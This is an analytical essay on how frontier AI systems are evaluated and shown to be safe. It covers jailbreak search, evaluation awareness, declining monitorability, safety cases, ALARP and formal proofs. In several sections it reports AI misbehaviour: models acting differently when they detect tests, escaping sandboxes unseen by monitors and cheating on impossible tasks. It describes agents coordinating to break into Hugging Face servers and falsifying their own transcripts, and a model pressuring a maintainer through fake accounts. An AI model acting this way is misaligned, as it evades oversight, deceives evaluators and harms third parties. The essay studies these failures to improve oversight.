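The calculation also assumes that later requests resemble the sample, but someone trying to misuse the model will not send typical requests. If one wording in 100,000 gets past the safeguards, 1,000 random trials have a 99% chance of missing all such wordings. A user whose program tries 300,000 wordings has a 95% chance of finding one, and can then reuse and share it. For anyone who has that wording, the failure rate may rise from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 100%.

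More random trials would not fix this, because the problem is how people choose their requests. Evaluators have to search for weaknesses as an attacker would. If they find nothing in 200 hours, they have learned something about how hard the weaknesses are to find, but they have no failure rate to multiply by 100 million. Attackers may also have more time or come up with a new method.

The model may also change after testing. A developer can retrain it, connect it to new tools or let it work longer on each task, and anyone who has downloaded its weights can retrain it too. The original 1,000 trials will then have tested a version that people no longer use.

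### When a model recognises the test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The cars passed properly conducted tests but polluted far more on the road. An AI model could produce the same kind of false result, without anyone intending it, if it learned to tell tests from real use and behaved better in tests.

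Current models often consider whether they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on AISI's work by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. A model can consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently.

Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring whether a model behaves differently when it treats a situation as a test. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviewed each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that doing so had affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models, as cheema reports in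 *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little idea of which way the choices changed, or by how much. This matters a great deal for anyone trying to use the results. Take a model that does something harmful in 5% of situations it treats as real and never in ones it treats as tests:

| Share of test situations the model treats as tests | Harmful behaviour in the test | Harmful behaviour in real use |
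|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 43% | 2.9% | 5% |
| 96% | 0.2% | 5% |

To check whether a model behaved differently because it recognised a test, a developer could suppress the internal signals that accompany recognition and run the test again. If behaviour stays the same, the original result deserves more trust. If it gets worse, the difference is a rough estimate of the error in the original result, although suppressing the signals may have side effects.

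Evaluators have good reason not to excuse harmful behaviour because a model thinks it is in a simulation. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated a cybersecurity test in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, had attacked real people. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

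### Why models are becoming harder to monitor

Evaluators can check a good result by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. A refusal to cheat means less if the reasoning shows that the model expected to be watched. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make such checks possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

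AISI first tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing down their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also plan something harmful unseen, though the experiment does not show that any model does so.

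AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to do it consistently over tens of thousands of words.

In a third experiment, researchers told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for an unreleased model from a developer that AISI did not name. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

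These models were following instructions, so the figures don't measure how often a model would try to escape on its own. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is difficult to hide or needs long reasoning. But developers have seen the same trend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, and that OpenAI reported a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

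### Abilities that tests miss

A model's score also depends on how hard evaluators try to bring out its abilities. In the sandbox experiment, Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of runs, even though AISI was testing a version with its safeguards switched off. The model escaped unnoticed in 45% of the remaining runs, or about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The 16% figure describes what happened when AISI simply asked. The 45% figure is a better guide to what somebody could do with the model after training it not to refuse.

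A model could also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that as of January, AISI had found models able to do this when told to, but had no evidence of models doing it spontaneously. Several generations of models have appeared since.

Cheating distorts results in the other direction, because a model that cheats can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its own evaluations and treats the number of detected cases as a minimum, since the monitor may miss some. In one case, a model was given a cybersecurity task that staff had accidentally made impossible, and it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

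Tests eventually become too easy, or "saturated". If every new model answers 98% of the questions correctly, the test no longer distinguishes a model slightly above a danger threshold from one far above it. A critic quoted in *wunan's shortform* pointed out that in one system card, Anthropic had described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. The company also reported a survey in which its heaviest users of AI typically thought it doubled their productivity.

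Surveys are a weak substitute for tests. In a May review, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the survey behind that conclusion gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Such answers can mislead. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR estimated the company's overall progress at about twice the old rate.

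### The break-in at Hugging Face

A test of a dangerous capability can itself do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not intend to release, could exploit software flaws. It gave them tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark, switched off its usual safeguards, and ran the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access.

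Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the codes that proved success, but assumed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked so that they could defeat this check, which OpenAI apparently had not built.

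Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, despite earlier warnings. In May, agents had used the same software store to exchange notes. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI took the store offline after finding that agents had gained control of it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

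California is suing OpenAI over the attack. A law that applied only when a developer released a model would not have covered the attack, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

The incident also casts doubt on the tests. Agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so an evaluator who tests one agent at a time may underestimate what a thousand can do. Evaluators also rely on transcripts to find out what a model did, but the agents learned to falsify parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

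AISI had a similar failure the same month. It gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

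AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October. By then, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. The changes were clearly necessary and make the tests safer to run, but they may also make them less realistic and easier for a model to recognise.

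### METR's access to Anthropic

An outsider who reads a system card usually cannot tell how well the developer ran its tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees received workspace and company equipment.

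METR's first major question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it was mostly checking and reinterpreting Anthropic's evidence.

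Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The AECI scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Estimates this uncertain cannot establish whether a company has passed a threshold of twice its earlier rate.

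METR also reviewed the August risk report, including a private version. Anthropic had stated publicly that the speed-up was not yet a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the company's private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

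Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but when an estimate is this close to the threshold, what should happen depends on who bears the burden of proof. If Anthropic had needed to show that it was below the threshold, an indicator of 1.97 and a private admission that the true figure might exceed 2 would not have been enough.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and state where a redaction mattered, but it thought readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

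Investors rely on auditors in much the same way, since they never see an auditor's working papers. But auditors check accounts against detailed public rules, and PCAOB inspectors can review those papers afterwards. METR has no such rules to apply, and no inspector checks its work.

METR's independence also has limits, even though no fee is involved, because it needs companies to let it in. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. The attack produced so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

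METR has nevertheless criticised companies that give it access, in its May and November reviews. An outside group with this much access can find differences between a company's public and private statements that nobody could detect from a system card.

### Ratings of developers' frameworks

Developers' promises must be clear before an evaluator can check whether they were kept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what 12 companies commit to in their frameworks. The researchers, from SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion and gave quotations and reasons for the 780 scores.

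Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

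SaferAI's percentages rate what companies had written rather than safety itself, so a careful company with a vague document would score lower than a company that ignored its own detailed one. The criteria also come from a risk management model that one of the researchers had helped develop, and a critic could reasonably weight the criteria differently. The combined scores are more persuasive because they show that at least one competitor had already accepted each commitment that the others left out.

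Analysis and evaluation is the part that connects test results to decisions, and it has the lowest combined score. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also left important steps, such as pausing development, to their own discretion, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". California can now fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, but a breach would be hard to prove when a company has promised only to do what it considers appropriate.

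## What would count as demonstrating that an AI system is safe?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have required safety cases from operators of hazardous facilities for decades. Operators must explain why their test results mean that the risk is acceptable, not just show that they ran the promised tests. Most AI developers' frameworks do not explain how test results lead to a decision about release.

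*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to use safety cases for AI. It stressed that a safety case must reach a conclusion about outcomes, so stating that the developer used state-of-the-art tests is not enough. Reviewers should assume that a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. A developer that followed its own safety framework would also have to show why following it keeps the risk acceptable, which no American state law requires.

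### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and released radioactive material. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry responded by adopting safety cases in 1965. Regulators were moving from writing detailed rules to setting goals and letting the operator, who knew the plant better, work out how to meet them.

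The method spread after the destruction of Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform had a permit system to prevent such mistakes, but workers did not follow it properly, and a government inspector who visited the month before had not noticed.

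Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator submit a safety case. Regulations made in 1992 required operators to have their safety cases accepted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, so production could stop if HSE found the argument unconvincing. Railways adopted the method after a fire at King's Cross station in 1987 and a crash at Clapham in 1988. High-rise housing adopted it after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

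### As low as reasonably practicable

A British operator usually has to show that it has reduced risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avoid. The employer has to prove this.

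ALARP is stricter than Hand's formula, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a blast wall on an oil platform would halve the yearly chance of an explosion that kills 100 workers, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Over 20 years, it would prevent one death on average (100 × 0.0005 × 20). If preventing a death is valued at £2 million and the wall costs £5 million, the operator could leave it out under Hand's formula but might have to build it under ALARP, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is arguably not grossly disproportionate. The law sets no fixed multiple, though HSE staff have used factors of roughly 2 to 10, depending on how high the risk already is.

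By itself, ALARP would allow a very dangerous activity if nobody could find an affordable way to make it safer. HSE therefore treats some risks as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances. Under its 2001 guidelines, the limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

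Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, suggest using ALARP to decide which AI risks to accept. But they note that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to carry an infinite cost. No precaution would then be grossly disproportionate, including never building the model. A usable version for AI would need limits like HSE's and a way to estimate how much each precaution lowers the risk.

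### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement the developer wants others to accept, such as "this model cannot guide a novice through the work". The evidence might be a score of 20% on a test of practical knowledge. The argument connects the two, for example by explaining why any model able to guide a novice would score much higher. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. For example, the testers may have phrased the questions badly, so that the model scored lower than it could have.

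Suppose a developer claims that its model, offered only through its own website for the next six months, does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. It first has to define "materially". Amazon's definition, in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), covers a model whose expert-level instruction would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is a high threshold. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 would make a successful attack 50 times as likely but would not meet the threshold, because a 1 in 20 chance is not reliable.

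The simplest argument is that the model is not capable enough to help. A short version might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the kinds of help a novice would need | Analysis by outside specialists | The specialists overlooked an easier route |
| The model is bad at giving that help | Tests with the safeguards switched off | The testers did not bring out the model's full ability |
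| Novices with the model do no better than novices with only the internet | A controlled trial on harmless stand-in tasks | The trial was too small, or real attackers try harder |
| This will stay true for six months | New tests after every change to the model | Users combine the model with new tools |

Developers can easily overstate what a trial shows, even though trials look like the strongest evidence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early studies, an OpenAI trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants and an exercise by the research organisation RAND. Neither found a statistically significant advantage for people with access to AI, but this does not show that AI gave no advantage.

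Suppose 8 of 50 people succeed with the model and 5 of 50 succeed without it. The difference of six percentage points is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +19 points, so the model might nearly triple the success rate. If about 10% of people succeed either way, the developer would need about 280 people in each group to rule out an increase of five points, and nearly 7,000 in each to rule out an increase of one point.

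More recent evidence makes a claim of inability harder to defend. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models often raised novices to expert level or above on biology tasks done on a computer. These gains may not carry over to laboratory work, where *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the evidence as mixed. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several major developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

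### Arguing from safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that a model, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a chosen threshold. Specialists write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid team tries to get answers to them despite the safeguards. The developer records how long this takes, then estimates how many would-be attackers would give up and how much the rest would gain.

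Suppose 100 novices a year make a serious attempt. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI and a 1 in 1,000 chance with an unrestricted model. If the safeguards stop 98 of them from getting any useful help, the expected number of successes a year is:

| Situation | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|
| No model | 0.001 |
| Model without safeguards | 0.1 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.003 |

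The safeguarded model therefore adds about 0.002 successes a year, or one every 500 years. If somebody publishes a method that defeats the safeguards for everyone, and the developer takes a month to fix it, that month alone adds about 0.008, four times as much as a whole normal year. The speed of repair can matter more than how well the safeguards usually work, so Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep searching for weaknesses after release, forecast the risk a month ahead, and restrict access if necessary before the risk reaches the threshold.

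This safety case is much closer to demonstrated safety than a promise to run tests. Its weakest inputs are the number of people who would try and how persistent they would be, which the developer must take largely from expert opinion. If the experts are wrong by a factor of ten about the number of attempts, the resulting estimate will be too. The safety case does at least state that number explicitly, so a reviewer can challenge it.

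### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who come from established safety engineering, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not much of the method. They mainly object that AI safety cases mostly concern a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't fail in testing. They want developers to begin the safety case before training and keep it up to date until they retire the model. It should record each hazard, what the developer did about it, and who accepted the remaining risk.

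Late tests are a poor substitute for safe design, but the comparison with engines has limits. Engineers know why a thicker blade is stronger, whereas AI developers often do not know which training decisions make a model behave well. A full record of those decisions might therefore resemble the paperwork for aircraft software, which supports confidence without establishing a failure rate. The record would still help a reviewer find hazards nobody had considered.

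Habli and colleagues object that work on frontier models tends to consider dangerous capabilities apart from the setting where a model is used. Their "BIG" (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument combines a safety argument about the model with one about the system around it, including its users. It also covers trade-offs between safety and other values, such as privacy and fairness. Under this approach, a hospital that uses a general-purpose model to suggest treatments would have to consider whether doctors are too busy to catch the model's mistakes.

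A customer can build such an argument only if the developer provides part of it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write software for robots working alongside people. The company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but frontier developers do not currently supply one.

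### What developers have published

Google DeepMind published one of the most complete safety arguments in 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was as good as the best humans at acting unnoticed and understood its own situation well enough. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities.

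*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who spent a total of about four person-months on it. They praised the safety case's clear structure but found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or described which of its staff would use the model for what. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the ability to scheme in real use. Google DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters (reasons the safety argument might fail) without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable.

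The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was hiding anything. This shows that ordinary checks can miss a single disastrous change. It is weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage, which was Google DeepMind's real subject, but the top-level claim was broad enough for the objection to apply.

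Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024, and the risk reports that METR has reviewed are a similar kind of argument. OpenAI took up the idea after the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

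On 18 November, OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* how it limits the risks from its models between training and release. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. An internal safety group may check the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. The reviews depend on evidence, as a safety case does, but no regulator has to accept the result, whereas HSE has to accept the safety case for an oil platform.

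The same document contains a good example of a defeater. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to be cut off from the internet used a badly configured address-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time needed to notice a problem, and an automatic system stops the job when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

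### Which claims the evidence can support

Claims about a specific mechanism are the easiest to support. OpenAI can measure the 35-second halt time by repeatedly ordering a halt. A developer can also show that a weak model cannot do a demanding task, or that skilled testers needed several hours to bypass a safeguard.

The argument that the best models are safe because they lack dangerous abilities is failing in some of the areas that matter most. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to base its argument for release on safeguards.

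Nobody can yet support the claim that a frontier model will not choose to do harm. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI thinks that training models to behave as intended is not reliable enough on its own to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Good behaviour in tests is limited evidence when a model may recognise that it is being tested. An argument about one agent also may not hold for many agents working together, and OpenAI has put 10,000 to work on a single mathematics problem.

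Developers also cannot currently show that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below a given number. Buhl and colleagues used a limit of 1 in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people, purely as an illustration. A developer could calculate a risk estimate to compare with such a limit, but no existing evidence could justify the inputs.

### The Nimrod Review

Preparing a safety case can itself become a procedure. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet on behalf of the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

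*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave called the affair "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". Those involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a documentation exercise. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified without making this clear to the ministry.

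Defenders of safety cases reply that BAE's work broke the basic rules of the method. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep the method, and recommended shorter documents that the people who operate the equipment could understand. This is a fair defence of the idea but less comforting for a legislature. The Nimrod had the features that a law could easily require, including a document, a list of hazards and an outside adviser, but nobody seriously tried to find out whether the aircraft was dangerous.

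AI could make this failure more common. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write documents, which can look coherent even when no one understands the argument. They propose requiring whoever approves a release to explain the safety case, predict what would happen under changed conditions, and state what they do not understand. They have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

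### Looking for reasons to say no

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for supporting evidence. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case tried to counter this by setting out to show that the model was not safe to use. They also built three opposing cases, one of which argued that tests of a model's outward behaviour alone can never justify such a high-stakes decision. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends the simpler precaution of recording every defeater with its possible impact and giving reasons for dismissing any, so that a later reviewer can check whether those reasons were good.

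These methods need outsiders with time and access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This gives them much better access than the Google DeepMind reviewers had, but OpenAI can still release a model they consider unsafe.

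It is uncertain how well safety cases work even in older industries. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible rather than because anyone had proved they prevent accidents. Major accidents are too rare for an easy comparison between countries that use safety cases and those that don't.

### Safe enough for whom?

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues call their threshold T and don't give it a value. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case had to define severe harm themselves, as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. Google DeepMind had said that society should decide which harms are severe, but each developer decides for itself until that happens.

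Other industries managed for years with only rough agreement on acceptable risk, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has never defined "adequate protection" as a number. But the NRC decides on behalf of the public whether a reactor is safe enough. For AI, a legislature could set a limit on risk itself or assign that decision to a regulator. Choosing the limit is a political decision that better testing cannot replace.

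### Mathematical guarantees

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed going beyond arguments for safety to mathematical proof. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification, which states precisely which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it does not. Either guarantee depends on the world model being accurate.

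For a robot arm, the world model would describe the arm's motors and the space around it, and the specification might forbid the arm from moving faster than a set speed when a person is near. The AI could propose a movement with a proof that it is safe, and a small, trusted program could check the proof before the arm moves. The proof would not have to cover the AI model's billions of internal numbers.

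One objection was that such proofs take too much work. Researchers needed roughly 20 person-years to develop and verify seL4, an operating-system core of under 10,000 lines of code. Feakins and colleagues likewise doubt that formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, can work on large neural networks when they have been hard to apply to simpler programs.

The objection that proofs about software take too much labour is now much weaker. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, was ready the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Proofs about software are often long and tedious rather than deep, so AI should make many of them practical. A developer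 can also accept such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, because a separate and much simpler program checks it.

Faster proving does not help with the world model, however. Suppose a proof limits the risk to 1 in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The total risk could then be as high as

0.000000001 + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

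That is 1 in 10,000, about 100,000 times the proven figure. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the world model, and only evidence about the world can reduce it. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) similarly argues that proofs apply to symbols and that descriptions of people and living things are too incomplete for strong guarantees.

Writing the specification is just as difficult. A proof that Boeing's MCAS software met its specification would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because the specification itself was flawed. For a chatbot, someone would have to define mathematically which answers help a weapon maker and which help a medical student, even though the same answer can help both.

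Guarantees are more realistic for parts of the system around a model than for the model itself. A developer could try to prove that the software isolating a training run never passes a message to the outside, and use the proof as evidence in a safety case. The proof would have to cover the whole route a message could take. In OpenAI's September incident, the weakness was in the settings of an address-lookup service, and a proof about the sandbox program alone would not have covered it.

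## Can following a procedure be an adequate standard for frontier AI?

Nobody can yet show that a frontier model's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is below a chosen number. People who favour procedural standards for AI reply that other industries manage without such a showing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Regulators approve drugs, and investors rely on audited accounts, because somebody has carried out prescribed procedures.
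2. Those procedures are adequate, although they do not prove that a drug is safe or that accounts are correct.
3. Frontier AI resembles drugs and audits in the ways that matter.
4. So prescribed procedures can be an adequate standard for frontier AI.

### How far the analogy holds

Drugs and company accounts are accepted only partly on procedure. The FDA can refuse a drug even if its maker ran every trial properly, and an auditor who has finished every test must still withhold a clean opinion if the evidence falls short. The procedure produces evidence, and somebody other than the seller then decides whether the evidence is good enough. The three American state laws on frontier AI require the procedure but give nobody the power to reject a model because the evidence is poor. Flight software is a closer precedent because regulators accept it based on how its makers worked, but in aviation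 independent investigators also study every crash.

The claim that these procedures are adequate holds up better, though the evidence is uneven. A useless drug has at most a 1 in 40 chance of passing a well-run trial, so the FDA knows roughly how often that procedure fails. Nobody has a comparable figure for audits or flight software. A company can also faithfully follow a worthless procedure. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, gives the example of the drug company S.E. Massengill, which checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance in 1937. The medicine passed these checks, but it contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people.

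The argument does establish that a lack of proof is not enough reason to reject a procedural standard. Whether a particular procedure is adequate for AI depends on what makes procedures work elsewhere, and the other fields suggest five conditions:

- Passing the procedure predicts that the product will be safe in use.
- Somebody other than the company under review writes the procedure.
- An independent body can refuse approval.
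- Mistakes come to light, and somebody corrects them.
- People can survive a single mistake.

Few industries meet all five. Reactor designers struggle to meet the last, so they add containment buildings to limit the harm from accidents that nobody foresaw.

### Does passing predict safety?

Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and 95% of the safe ones pass a set of tests. How much a pass is worth then depends on how many dangerous models also pass:

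| Share of dangerous models that pass | Dangerous models among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 9.5% |

In the bottom row, testing barely improves on the original one in ten. Nobody knows which row describes current tests. Models often recognise that they are being tested, and testing agents one at a time may miss what a thousand of them can do together. Frontier AI meets this condition when a weak model clearly cannot do a dangerous task, but the best models can now do many such tasks.

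### Who writes the procedure, and who can refuse?

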